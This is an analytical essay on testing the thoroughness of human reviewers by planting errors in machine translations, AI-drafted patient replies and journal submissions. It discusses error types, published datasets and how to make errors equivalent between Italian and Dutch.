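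Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth replied to a parent who had described textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as if the child had a stomach bug. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the fourth error.

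PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that at least 13 of 20 physicians missed each of four faulty drafts. On average, a physician missed two-thirds of them, and one corrected all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without changing a word. If at least 13 physicians missed an error and at most nine sent the draft untouched, at least four edited the draft, perhaps to soften the tone or add a greeting, but left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as proof of review would have counted these physicians as careful.

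The researchers knew in advance which drafts were faulty, so they could count missed errors much as one would with seeded errors in a translation. The checking differs because a post-editor has a source text that already contains the right meaning, whereas the physician reviewing the draft about the child with ketoacidosis had to work from a worried parent's message to a diagnosis that the draft had not suggested. Two of the four errors were of this kind. The outdated vaccination advice resembles QE4PE's corrupted acronyms because a reviewer has to know the right answer to notice the error. The misspelled medication is the most similar to a translation error, and at least 13 physicians missed that too.

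Biro and colleagues suggest that attention fell because most of the drafts were sound. This effect, known as vigilance decrement, is plausible. If it occurred with four faulty drafts in 18, it should be stronger in a translation where 12 of 325 segments contain a seeded error. But the study used only one proportion of faulty drafts, so it could not test this explanation. It also had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some of them might also have missed the ketoacidosis, so the draft may not have caused all the misses.

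Ninety percent of the physicians said they trusted the tool's performance and 75% considered its drafts safe to use, though 19 of the 20 had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. Their opinion of the tool was a poor indicator of how well they had caught errors, and the same may have been true in QE4PE.

### Errors planted in papers for journal referees

Medical journals have also used seeded errors to test their reviewers. For *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues wrote a fictitious report of a migraine drug trial with 10 major and 13 minor errors and sent it to the referees of the *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The 203 who reviewed it identified about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions.

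The same year, Godlee, Gale and Martyn reported a similar experiment at the *BMJ* in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They altered a real paper so that it contained eight weaknesses. The 221 referees who responded commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' identities or asking referees to sign their reports did not help them find more weaknesses.

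For *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) gave 607 *BMJ* referees three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors inserted. On the first paper, before any training, referees found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. On the two later papers the averages were 2.7 and 3.0, and referees who had attended a workshop or worked through a self-study package did only slightly better than those with no training.

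Referees' catch rates are hard to interpret because referees, unlike post-editors, advise an editor and do not have to repair the text. A referee who notices that a trial assigned its patients in a biased way may recommend rejection on that ground and not list the other eight faults. A post-editor who corrects one sentence still has to correct any errors in the next.

Early stopping cannot explain all the unreported errors, though. In the emergency medicine study, referees who recommended rejection reported 39% of the major errors, while those who recommended acceptance reported only 17%. The second group apparently found a paper with ten major errors fit to publish, so they had no fatal flaw to justify a short report.

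Referees are busy volunteers, so paid translators might respond better to training. Still, a manager would be unwise to assume that a short course has solved the problem without testing the translators on a second set of seeded errors.

### Comparing the rates

The table below compares these results with the QE4PE figure for editors without highlights. For the translation checks, it shows the share of annotators who marked the random words.

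| Test | Reviewers | Errors | Seeded or native | What counted as a catch | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QE4PE, no highlights | 6 professional post-editors | 13 critical errors | Seeded | Editing the error | 44% |
| ESA checks | Translators or bilingual speakers | Random words | Seeded | Marking the words | 56% |
| MQM checks | 10 experienced annotators | Random words | Seeded | Marking the words | 76% |
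| AI-assisted ESA checks | 21 professional translators | Random words | Seeded | Marking the words | 71% |
| Revision of an exam paper | 30 revisers | About 4 major accuracy errors | Native | Correcting the error | About 43% |
| AI-drafted patient messages | 20 physicians | 4 faulty drafts | Known in advance | Removing the error before sending | About 33% |
| Emergency medicine referees | 203 referees | 10 major errors | Seeded | Naming the error in the report | About 34% |
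| *BMJ* referees, 1998 | 221 referees | 8 weaknesses | Seeded | Commenting on the weakness | About 25% |
| *BMJ* referees, 2008 | 607 referees | 9 major errors in each of 3 papers | Seeded | Naming the error in the report | 29–33% |

The choice of errors alone could explain why annotators have the highest rate in the last column and journal referees the lowest, so the order doesn't show which reviewers are most careful. Anyone who reads the translation can see random words, but noticing a dropped negation requires checking the source, and noticing a missed diagnosis requires making the diagnosis. Within QE4PE, the editors without highlights did 57 points worse on the acronyms than on the other errors, which is a wider gap than that between the highest and lowest rates in the table.

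The scoring rules also differ. If the ESA row used the fall in score, it would read 86% and move to the top. The QE4PE row counts any edit to the seeded error, while the physician row counts only cases where the error is gone. Errors that referees noticed but didn't write down count as misses.

The larger studies are not necessarily better guides to how people review in general. With 607 referees, the *BMJ* could estimate very precisely how often its reviewers find those particular 27 major errors. A different set of 27 might have given quite a different figure, and adding referees would not have revealed this. The problem is worse in the physicians' study, since its overall rate comes from four drafts.

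Comparisons within a study are safer if everyone faced the same errors under the same rule and was randomly assigned to a condition. The *BMJ*'s comparison of trained and untrained referees meets these requirements, as does QE4PE's comparison of editors with and without highlights, although QE4PE's groups were far smaller. The ESA and MQM annotators faced the same random words, but the researchers recruited each group separately, so comparing their rates does not establish which method makes people more attentive.

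## Choosing which errors to insert

The same reviewers can look careful or careless depending on which errors the tester picks, as the corrupted acronyms in QE4PE showed. Testers therefore need to choose errors by a method that doesn't depend on their own sense of what is hard, and to do so before any reviewer sees the text.

### Four properties of a usable error

A seeded error is usable if it is serious, no competent reviewer would call it acceptable, it reads fluently, and reviewers can find it with the material they have. Many candidates meet only three of the four conditions, so it helps to check each condition separately.

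Test designers can check whether an error is serious by writing down what it would lead a reader to wrongly do or believe. WMT, which ran competitions in 2021 and 2022 for software that detects critical errors, defined these errors as misleading departures from the source that may have health, safety, legal, financial, religious or reputational consequences. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples* gives the 2021 guidelines for annotators, which treat sending a driver 20 miles instead of 20 kilometers as a critical error and changing "my page" to "my site" as a non-critical one.

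Some changes look serious but are defensible. Specia's guidelines accept "32 Fahrenheit" as a translation of "0 Celsius", and "I did not say this" for "I never said this". Test designers can catch such cases by showing several translators the source with the altered translation, asking whether they would let it stand, and dropping the error if anyone would. Some of the sentences should contain harmless rewordings instead of errors, to identify any translator who objects to everything. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) tests automatic metrics in a similar way, using acceptable variations as well as inserted errors.

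The source sentence also needs checking for errors. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, found that human and AI annotators sometimes blamed a translation for a fault in the English. One exam question had "terrestrial plants" instead of "terrestrial planets", and the German translation kept the mistake. If a tester seeds an error in a sentence like that, reviewers may reasonably disagree about the right correction.

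Native speakers can check fluency by reading the whole translated document without the source and marking anything that looks wrong. If they mark the planted error, a reviewer who catches it hasn't necessarily compared the translation with the source. Errors designed for testing software often fail this check. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022), a collection of damaged translations for testing automatic metrics, changes "relieve the pain with medication" to "relieve the pleasure with medication", which most readers would notice. In one of WMT's 2022 examples, deleting a central banker's name left a stray comma.

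Errors made by a fixed recipe can also share a pattern. WMT warned that its artificial errors were easy to detect for software trained on errors made the same way. On English–German, such a system scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while one trained only on ordinary quality ratings scored 0.11. A human reviewer may also begin to recognize the recipe after a dozen errors, even without thousands of examples to learn from.

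Another translator can check whether reviewers could find a seeded error. This translator gets the same tools as the reviewers and plenty of time, and is told only which segment contains the error. If the translator can't find and correct it, missing it in the real test isn't evidence that a reviewer was careless.

An error that passes both of these last checks is usually source-dependent, so a reviewer who catches it has compared the texts. Catching a nonsense word shows only that the reviewer read the sentence, as with the random words in WMT's attention checks. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022), another collection for testing metrics, includes nonsense words made by exchanging pieces of words, which turned "mass production" into "ins production". A tester could still insert one or two for diagnosis, because a reviewer who corrects a nonsense word but overlooks a missing negation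 nearby was evidently reading and may not have been comparing. Nonsense words should be excluded from the detection rate, though, because a few easy catches would inflate it.

### What each type of error tests

The table gives an invented example of each type, from leaflets that a hospital might translate from English into Italian.

| Type | English source | Italian with the error | What the Italian means |
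|---|---|---|---|
| Removed negation | Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine. | Prenda ibuprofene insieme a questo medicinale. | Take ibuprofen with this medicine. |
| Reversed adjective | Take the tablet on an empty stomach. | Prenda la compressa a stomaco pieno. | Take the tablet on a full stomach. |
| Swapped digits | Do not take more than 12 drops a day. | Non prenda più di 21 gocce al giorno. | Do not take more than 21 drops a day. |
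| Wrong name | Tell your doctor if you take Lasix. | Informi il medico se prende Losec. | Tell your doctor if you take Losec. |
| Corrupted acronym | Have your INR checked every week. | Faccia controllare l'IRN ogni settimana. | Have your IRN checked every week. |
| Wrong term | The blood test checks your kidney function. | L'esame del sangue controlla la funzionalità epatica. | The blood test checks your liver function. |
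| Over-literal title | Search our website for the video *Know Your Beat*. | Cerchi sul nostro sito il video *Conosci il tuo battito*. | The same, but with a title that the website does not use. |
| Addition | Do not drive for 24 hours. | Non guidi per 24 ore se avverte sonnolenza. | Do not drive for 24 hours if you feel drowsy. |
| Omission | Take one tablet a day for seven days. | Prenda una compressa al giorno. | Take one tablet a day. |

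To remove the negation, the tester deletes *non* and capitalizes the next word. Some languages require deleting more than one word. The resulting sentence must be believable. Many leaflets tell patients to take ibuprofen, but "Drink the disinfectant" would alarm anyone. To catch the error, the reviewer has to check whether the source sentence is negative, which takes no special knowledge. Missing it suggests that they read only the Italian, or matched its main words to the English without noticing that the negation was gone.

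Reversing an adjective means replacing it with an opposite that suits the same noun, here *vuoto* ("empty") with *pieno* ("full"). Verbs can be reversed too, so "the doctor may increase the dose" becomes "the doctor may reduce the dose". The tester should avoid statements that a reviewer can check from general knowledge. A pharmacist would question a leaflet that described a blood thinner as speeding up clotting, even without seeing the English. A reviewer who misses a well-chosen reversal probably only recognized the topic of the phrase. A subtler error changes how certain a statement is. Specia's guidelines count "with certainty" in place of "possibly" as a critical error, and Amrhein and colleagues created similar errors by replacing "might" with "will".

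Errors in numbers are the easiest to insert. The tester swaps two digits, or two figures in the same sentence, and keeps the result within a believable range, as Karpinska and colleagues did by choosing replacement month numbers from 1 to 12. The tester also checks the surrounding text, because percentages that no longer add up to 100 would reveal the change. Reviewers only have to compare the figures to catch these errors, so weak Italian or a lack of medical knowledge doesn't excuse a miss.

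To insert a wrong name, the tester substitutes another name of the same kind. Amrhein and colleagues' program replaced Madonna with "Garza" in a list that included Michael Jackson and Prince, where a reader might well notice the unfamiliar name without checking the source text. Swapping Lasix, a diuretic, for Losec, which reduces stomach acid, would probably be harder to notice because both are real drugs and their names look alike. Names often stay the same in translation, so a reviewer who misses this error may be in the habit of skipping them.

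Reviewers need knowledge as well as comparison to catch the remaining substitutions. To corrupt an acronym, the tester changes or reorders its letters. INR, a measure of how quickly blood clots, is the same in Italian, so anyone who compares the letters will see the error. An MRI scan is usually *RM* in Italian, so a reviewer who finds *MR* has to know the Italian form or look it up. Testers should record which sort of acronym they used, because missing an error in INR suggests that the reviewer didn't compare the letters, while missing one in *RM* may mean that they didn't know the Italian term. Testers should also consider what harm the error would do, since a meaningless acronym may only puzzle the patient, but one that names a different test could lead to the patient being sent for the wrong test.

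To insert a wrong term, the tester picks a related one that fits the grammar of the sentence, such as *epatica* ("of the liver") for *renale* ("of the kidneys"). Any professional working into Italian knows both words, so a miss suggests that the reviewer did not compare the translation with the source. But if the swapped terms are the names of two enzymes, as in QE4PE, the reviewer may have compared them and wrongly accepted one as the translation of the other.

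The tester makes an over-literal title by translating word for word a title that should have stayed in English or that has an established translation. The reviewer must recognize it as a title and check what the work is called. A reviewer who misses the error may not have known the work, or may have thought a translated title was more helpful. This type is the most likely to fail the tests of seriousness and acceptability. Under Specia's guidelines, a partly correct name is not an error if readers can still tell what it refers to. The hospital video qualifies only because patients need its exact title to find it.

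The best additions are short and change what the reader would do. Adding "if you feel drowsy" to a ban on driving turns it into advice that many patients will think doesn't apply to them. To notice the addition, a reviewer has to check each part of the Italian against the English. A reviewer who only checks that everything in the English appears in the Italian can miss the extra condition. Reviewers need that second check, though, to find omissions such as a missing "for seven days".

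### Borrowing from published lists

Testers can start from existing lists of critical error types. WMT's 2021 categories were toxicity, health and safety, named entities, sentiment or negation, and numbers, which included units, dates and times. In 2022 it used additions, deletions, named entities, numbers and changes of meaning. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) extended the 2021 list with incorrect instructions and a catch-all for other critical changes.

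These categories overlap. "Take ibuprofen with this medicine", where the source says not to, is both a negation error and a safety error. Al Sharou and Specia had three translators for each of three language pairs judge the same 100 sentences. The English–Italian translators' average agreement on whether a translation contained a critical error was 0.75, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the type of error was only 0.55. A tester can avoid this difficulty by recording what they changed ("deleted *non*") and noting the likely harm separately.

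The table leaves out toxicity because most readers will notice an insult in a hospital leaflet. For social media posts, the tester could instead remove a threat or slur that the source contains. Such deletions also count as critical under WMT's 2021 guidelines, and nothing in the milder translation shows the reader that something is missing.

*SynCED-EnDe 2025* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2025) presents the current successor to the WMT sets, built from recent English web text and its German translation. GPT-4o, an AI model from OpenAI, inserted one error per sentence. The evaluation set has 500 altered sentences, 100 for each of five error types, which the researchers checked by hand after three rounds of AI checks. GPT-4o also rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on several scales, and its ratings of obviousness and severity were largely unrelated. If human judgments follow the same pattern,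 a tester can find serious errors at every level of difficulty.

The formula for the dataset's difficulty score needs correcting before reuse. The published formula includes the term 0.35 × (6 − *O*), where *O* runs from 1 for a very obvious error to 5 for an extremely subtle one. This term adds 1.75 points for the most obvious errors and 0.35 for the subtlest, although the score is supposed to rise with difficulty. Replacing 6 − *O* with *O* fixes this.

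Two larger datasets are DEMETR, with about 31,000 examples of 35 types of change, all in translations into English, and ACES, with 36,476 examples covering 68 types and 146 language pairs. In both, a metric passes if it scores the better translation higher than the worse one. Their rules for constructing errors are useful for testing people, but their severity ratings need care. DEMETR rates a missing prepositional phrase as "major", one level below critical, yet a patient whose instructions are missing "for seven days" may go on taking the tablets for months. Severity depends on the particular sentence, so a tester can't simply look it up by error type.

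Testers also should not rely on quality-estimation software to judge which errors are serious. Karpinska and colleagues found that COMET-QE, one such program, was more sensitive to repeated and misspelled words than to replaced names. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which plants errors in farm-machinery manuals to train a detector, cites an earlier test in which even a strong quality-estimation model missed antonyms and removed negations.

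Newer test sets include Span-ACES, which adds the location of each error to ACES. Thellmann and colleagues published a cleaned version with 1,407 items in 2026. *XQ-MEval* (2026) is designed to have translations of matching quality across languages, so that a metric's scores can be compared between them. The Classical Chinese benchmark covers errors that general lists tend to leave out, such as giving an ancient word its modern sense. The metrics tested on it often failed to penalize these errors.

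### Are omissions harder to catch?

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak removed the statements about preregistration and about reporting every measure, and no system flagged their absence.

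This pattern doesn't establish how much harder omissions are to catch. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, and he made it harder partly by deleting text, so the omissions may have been difficult by design. The article also doesn't say how many of the 100 errors were omissions, and seven misses would be a high rate out of ten but a low one out of 60. Litvak checked only some of the errors and scoring by hand.

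The AI systems also had a harder task than a post-editor, who has the complete English text to compare against. They saw only the altered paper, so they had to realize that a statement ought to be there. But having both versions may not be enough. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which AI models did badly at identifying missing passages even when they were given the document both with and without them.

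There is less evidence about people. QE4PE's researchers labeled none of their seeded errors an omission, but the missing negation is one in effect. Of the 24 editors, 10 caught it and 20 caught the addition. This comparison uses one error of each kind, in different sentences.

The translation system's own errors offer another hint. In the sample they graded, Sarti and colleagues' annotators marked 102 mistranslations and six omissions in the unedited Italian and Dutch translations combined. The edited versions averaged 72.5 mistranslations and 5.5 omissions across the four highlight conditions, so editing reduced mistranslations by more than a quarter but hardly reduced omissions. With so few omissions, one or two different judgments by the graders would change this result, and the editors may have introduced some of the omissions themselves. The Italian versions edited with unsupervised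 highlights had five omissions, compared with two in the machine's translation.

People probably also find omissions harder to catch, because a reviewer who reads the translation first sees no suspicious word to stop at. A direct test would use two similar sentences. Half the reviewers would see a phrase missing from sentence A and an extra phrase in sentence B, and the other half would see the reverse. With enough pairs, the tester could separate the effect of omission from the difficulty of particular sentences.

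Omissions also take some skill to make, because deleting words by hand can leave bad grammar or stray punctuation. Amrhein and colleagues used a program that removes a phrase from the source sentence and machine-translates both the full and shortened versions. It keeps the pair only if deleting words from the longer translation produces the shorter one. The shorter translation can then be placed beside the full source, where it reads fluently but omits the phrase. *XQ-MEval*'s instructions for inserting omissions sensibly limit each deletion to a single word or phrase that carries important information, never a whole clause.

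### Settling the mix in advance

After seeing reviewers' results, a tester can easily justify dropping errors that nobody caught or adding ones that would have made the test look harder. Choosing the mix of errors in advance can remove this temptation.

1. List the types of error that would do most harm in the texts the reviewers normally handle, and decide how many of each to use. Dosage leaflets call for numbers, negations and omissions. Equal counts, as in SynCED-EnDe, make the types easier to compare.
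2. Write about twice as many candidates as the test needs, with no more than one per segment, to avoid the problem of QE4PE's paired acronyms.
3. Show the altered documents to native speakers without the source, and discard any error they notice.
4. Have at least three translators judge independently whether each remaining error is critical and whether they would let it stand. Include some unaltered sentences and harmless rewordings. None of these translators should take part in the test itself.
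5. Ask another translator to find and correct each error with the reviewers' tools.
6. Draw the final errors at random from the survivors of each type, and save a dated list with the original wording, the altered wording and the expected correction.

The translators in step 4 need a short briefing as well as written guidelines. In Al Sharou and Specia's English–Italian group, one translator had attended a training session, another had asked for clarification, and the third had only the written material. Agreement between the first two was 0.91, but the third agreed with them at only 0.65 and 0.70. Three people per language are too few to prove that training made the difference, but a briefing takes little effort. It should cover the purpose of the text and its readers, since a translator who doesn't know that patients will follow the leaflet at home may well rate a missing "for seven days"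 as minor.

Requiring all three translators to call an error critical will exclude some errors that really are critical. This is reasonable, because if a reviewer leaves in an error that one of the translators considered harmless, the tester can't be sure whether the reviewer missed it or also considered it harmless. The translators don't need to agree on the type of error, because the tester made the change and knows what it was.

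The report should give the results for each type of error before any total. Suppose ten reviewers each see three removed negations, three wrong numbers, three wrong names and three omissions, so there are 30 chances to catch each type. They catch 15 negations, 27 numbers, 21 names and 9 omissions. The total is 72 of 120, or 60%, but the separate rates, such as 90% for numbers and 30% for omissions, are more useful to a manager. They suggest that these reviewers already compare numbers carefully but need a way to check that nothing has been left out of the translation.

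## Making the errors equivalent in two translation directions

Organizations that translate into several languages can use seeded errors to compare how thorough their reviewers are in each, but only if the errors are about equally hard to catch in every language. Sarti and colleagues planted the same 13 errors in QE4PE's Italian and Dutch translations to compare the two directly. But the same change can be almost invisible in one language and obvious in another, so copying the errors across isn't enough to make them equally hard to catch.

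### What the QE4PE design held constant

Italian and Dutch editors worked from the same English documents, and each error was in the same segment and of the same type in both languages. For example, if the Dutch translation of a sentence lost its negation, the Italian translation did too.

The documents also had to pass the same quality filters in both languages. A document's average XCOMET score had to be between 0.3 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is best, and no segment could score below 0.3. XCOMET had to flag between 3 and 20 possible errors in the document, covering no more than 30% of its words.

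Using the same source text removes one important difference, because some English passages are hard to translate into almost any language. Carl and Toledo Báez (2019), in *Machine translation errors and the translation process*, had eight professional Spanish translators and 16 Chinese translation students mark the errors in Google Translate's versions of six English texts. People translating into very different languages tended to spend longer reading the English words whose Spanish version had the wrong meaning.

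Fluency errors, such as bad grammar, showed no such link. They depend on the target language, so the mix of errors around a seeded error can differ even when the source text is the same. Accuracy errors made up 84% of the errors marked in Chinese and 47% of those in Spanish. Spelling, punctuation and word-form errors made up 3% in Chinese and 22% in Spanish.

Italian and Dutch are more alike than Spanish and Chinese, but QE4PE has a similar imbalance. Graders checked a sample of the unedited translations and marked 95 minor errors in each language, but 55 major errors in Italian and 39 in Dutch. Italian had more major errors in style and grammar (29 against 7), while Dutch had somewhat more in accuracy (32 against 26). Different people graded each language, so one group may have been stricter. If the difference is real, Italian editors had more clumsy wording to distract them.

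The filters cannot rule out such differences because they rely on XCOMET, whose scores may not be comparable across the two languages. Sarti and colleagues found that XCOMET greatly underestimated how much post-editing improved the texts, especially the biomedical ones. They also filtered the documents before planting the errors, so the altered sentences were never filtered.

### When the same change makes unequal errors

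The Dutch sentence that lost its negation, *Er werden geen significante verschillen gevonden* ("No significant differences were found"), is still grammatical without *geen*. One natural Italian version is *Non è stata trovata alcuna differenza significativa*. Deleting *non* leaves *È stata trovata alcuna differenza significativa*, which is ungrammatical because the singular *alcuna* means "any" here and needs a negative before it. An Italian editor would notice the error without looking at the English.

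The effect of deleting *non* depends on the Italian wording, so the tester has to check each translation. If it has *nessuna* ("no") instead of *alcuna*, deleting *non* leaves a sentence that is ungrammatical but still sounds negative. If it has the plural *Non sono state trovate differenze significative*, deleting *non* reverses the meaning and leaves the sentence grammatical, as deleting *geen* does in Dutch. For the version with *alcuna*, a fair match for the Dutch error is *È stata trovata una differenza significativa* ("A significant difference was found"), which takes two changes instead of one.

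Acronyms can cause a less obvious problem. "IQ" stays IQ in Dutch but becomes *QI* in Italian. One of QE4PE's Italian translations has *QI* in a sentence that keeps the English acronym SES, for socioeconomic status. If a tester reverses the letters of the acronym in both translations, the Dutch will have *QI*, which visibly differs from the English, but the Italian will have *IQ*, which matches it. Checking the Italian against the English would therefore make the error look correct. Many Italian readers would also understand *IQ*, so it may not be a serious error. Using an acronym that both languages keep, such as INR, avoids this problem.

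A wrong term may not agree grammatically with the words around it. "The nerve was damaged" is *Il nervo era danneggiato* in Italian and *De zenuw was beschadigd* in Dutch. To change the nerve to an artery in Dutch, the tester only has to replace *zenuw* with *slagader*. In Italian, replacing *nervo* with *arteria* also requires a different article and a different ending on "damaged", giving *L'arteria era danneggiata*. Dutch swaps can also require a different article, since some nouns take *het* instead of *de*. The enzyme error in QE4PE avoids the problem in Italian because *fosfatasi* and *chinasi* are both feminine.

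Gender also produces native errors in Italian that cannot occur in Dutch. In one QE4PE post, the writer says twice that they may not be ready. The Italian translation uses the masculine *pronto* the first time and the feminine *pronta* in the next segment. The Dutch word for "ready", *klaar*, does not change with the speaker's gender.

Italian and Dutch both use a comma where English has a decimal point, so number formats should not favor either language. They matter if the test also includes a language such as Japanese, which uses the decimal point. If a translator keeps the point in "1.125 grams", the Japanese is correct, but an Italian or Dutch reader will take it for more than a kilogram, even though the digits match the English in all three languages. Times of day allow an error in Dutch that has no equivalent in Italian. *Half drie* looks like "half past three" but means half past two,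 so using it for "half past three" makes a fluent and potentially harmful error.

The Netherlands and Italy have different customs for translating titles. The film *Home Alone* kept its English title in the Netherlands, but in Italy it is *Mamma, ho perso l'aereo* ("Mom, I missed the plane"). If a tester replaces the title with a literal translation in both languages, a Dutch reviewer only has to restore the English, while an Italian reviewer has to know or look up the Italian title. Italians are also more used to seeing film titles in their own language, so the literal version may look less suspicious to them.

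A tester who wants to compare languages should match the effect of each error, even if the edits that produce it differ. Both versions of the error should lead the reader to the same false belief, read equally well, and require the same kind of checking to catch. If one language has no equivalent error, the tester can drop the error from the comparison and still use it to test reviewers in the other language.

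### What differed between Italian and Dutch in QE4PE

The published table of seeded errors combines the Italian and Dutch editors, so it shows almost nothing about how the two directions compare. The six editors who worked without highlights, three Italian and three Dutch, made 34 catches in total. If four of the six caught an error, for example, between one and three of them could have been Italian. Summed over all 13 errors, these limits mean that the Italian editors could have made anywhere from 8 to 26 of their 39 possible catches.

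The released data can settle this, because the dataset's Hugging Face page lists the target language, the type of highlight, and the text before and after editing for every segment, and Sarti and colleagues later added tags for the critical errors. The main task has data from 25 translators, one more than the core group, apparently because one was a replacement, so any split of the results would need to account for the extra translator.

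Sarti and colleagues report that, without highlights, the Italian editors changed 5% of the characters and the Dutch editors 14%. With highlights, the Italian editors changed more (12% to 16%) and the Dutch editors changed less (9% to 11%). The researchers say this difference between the languages was consistent across all the editors, and they suggest that cultural factors may affect how people respond to highlights.

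The results are more complicated when broken down by speed group. Each language had only three editors who worked without highlights, one from each group, so each percentage below is a single editor's result.

| Editor without highlights | Italian, biomedical | Dutch, biomedical | Italian, social media | Dutch, social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 1% | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| Average speed | 5% | 19% | 14% | 32% |
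| Slower | 2% | 10% | 5% | 18% |

The two faster editors changed almost the same amount. Much of the gap comes from the Dutch editor of average speed, without whom the Dutch figure would be about 9%.

The same editor also explains nearly all of the apparent drop in how much Dutch editors changed when they had highlights. The three average-speed Dutch editors with highlights changed about 8% of the biomedical text and 12% of the social media posts, far less than their colleague without highlights. In the faster and slower groups, Dutch editors changed about as much with highlights as without. The Italian increase is more convincing because it appears in all three speed groups and both kinds of text.

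None of this shows which editors caught more seeded errors, since the amount of editing is a poor guide to thoroughness.

The oracle highlights allow a more direct comparison. They marked words that at least two of three professionals had changed at the start of the study, and they covered 5 of the 13 seeded errors in Italian and 11 in Dutch. These professionals almost certainly edited the seeded text. In both languages, at least two of the three changed the literal title *L'ultimo di noi* or its Dutch counterpart, and they would have had little reason to change the correct English title.

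Requiring two editors out of three exaggerates the difference between individuals. If each editor independently has the same chance *p* of changing any seeded error, the chance that at least two of three will change it is

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

Covering 5 of 13 errors gives a *p* of about 42%, and covering 11 of 13 gives about 75%. The gap between individual editors would then be 33 percentage points, compared with 46 points for the highlights. These are rough estimates because real errors vary in difficulty, but the difference is still large.

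XCOMET highlighted eight of the errors in each language. It highlighted two acronyms only in Italian, and the swapped numbers and the wrong enzyme only in Dutch. This suggests that neither set was much more conspicuous to software overall. People may respond to different clues, however, and the totals can be equal even if some errors are easier to notice in Italian and others in Dutch.

### Why the two groups may have differed

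The Dutch group caught 11 errors and the Italian group caught 5. The Dutch professionals may have been more thorough, or the errors may have been easier to notice in Dutch. The Dutch group also changed more in general, with oracle highlights covering 20% of the text, compared with 15% in Italian. That could explain some of the difference in errors caught, but that difference is proportionally much larger.

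Recruitment could also matter. Two translation companies, Translated in Italy and Global Textware in the Netherlands, supplied the participants. Sarti and colleagues don't say which company recruited whom, but if each supplied translators into its own country's language, a difference between the companies would look like a difference between the languages. In the questionnaires, nine of the 12 Dutch core editors rated their English at C2, the highest level on the European scale, compared with four of the 12 Italians. An editor doesn't need C2 English to notice that two numbers differ, but might need it to follow a dense medical abstract. All the Dutch editors worked full time, while three of the Italians worked part time, including two of the three Italians who edited without highlights.

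The Dutch editors may also have had higher standards. When asked whether the machine translations were generally of high quality, the three Dutch editors without highlights gave scores of 3, 2 and 2 out of 5, while the three Italians gave 4, 3 and 3. Yet the graders marked fewer major errors in Dutch than in Italian, which fits this explanation unless the Dutch graders were more lenient.

With so few people, the difference may come from the individual editors rather than the languages. In *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared the edits that six professionals per language had made to QE4PE's texts. The overlap between one editor's changes and those of the other five averaged only 0.41, where 1 means they changed exactly the same words. They conclude that individual preferences can seriously distort evaluations that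 rely on a single annotator. Using three editors reduces this problem, but one unusual editor can still shift the average a long way, as the Dutch editing rates show.

I would not conclude from this evidence that Dutch and Italian translators generally differ in how much they edit. The gap in oracle highlights is harder to dismiss, because it concerns the seeded errors themselves and involves different people, but it could still come from the errors, the editors, or both. To separate these causes, a study would need more editors per language, ideally from at least two companies in each country, and errors already known to be equivalent.

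### Checking the errors before the test

The checks for choosing errors apply in each language separately. Comparing languages also requires checking that the two versions of an error match.

Back-translation tests whether the altered sentences mean the same thing in both languages. A translator who has not seen the English source translates each one back into English, and the tester compares the results. The Dutch sentence without *geen* should come back as "Significant differences were found", and the Italian version with *una* as "A significant difference was found". These would mislead a reader in the same way. The version with *nessuna* would probably come back as "No significant difference was found", so the tester would know that the Italian error had not removed the negation. Specia's guidelines use back-translations in a similar way, to show annotators what an error means. In one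 example, "darthveder edited this wrong!" comes back as "darth father edited this wrong!", because the system had translated part of a username.

A person should do the back-translation, because software may turn an ungrammatical sentence into fluent English. People do this too, so back-translation can't show whether the altered sentence reads naturally.

To check that the errors are equally conspicuous in both directions, the tester can ask native speakers to rate the fluency of each sentence without seeing the source. Some raters see the original translation and others the altered one. Italian and Dutch raters may use the scale differently, so the tester should compare how far the rating falls in each language. Suppose the Dutch sentence's rating falls from 4.5 to 4.4 out of 5 when the negation is removed, and the Italian sentence's rating falls from 4.2 to 2.9. The Italian error is much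 more conspicuous, and the tester should rewrite it.

A pilot then shows whether reviewers catch the two versions about equally often. QE4PE's first stage could have served as one. Judging by the highlights, at least two of the three professionals per language changed four of the errors in both languages, seven only in Dutch, one only in Italian, and one in neither. If the languages were equally likely to come out ahead on each of the eight errors that differed, a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 would happen about 7% of the time. That figure assumes that the errors are independent, although the same three people per language edited all of them. The result is a reason to inspect the seven errors, but it does not prove that they were easier to catch in Dutch.

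Small pilots can reveal only large differences. If seven of ten Italian reviewers catch an error and four of ten Dutch reviewers do, chance could easily explain the gap. If nine Italian reviewers catch it and only one Dutch reviewer does, the tester should look for a fault in the Dutch version.

### Separating a harder error from weaker reviewers

A pilot can't show whether an error was harder to spot in Dutch or the Dutch reviewers were less thorough. Designers of educational tests face the same problem when they translate exams, so they look for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of getting a question right. In a seeded-error test, the groups are the reviewers in each language, and the number of other seeded errors a reviewer caught can serve as the measure of ability.

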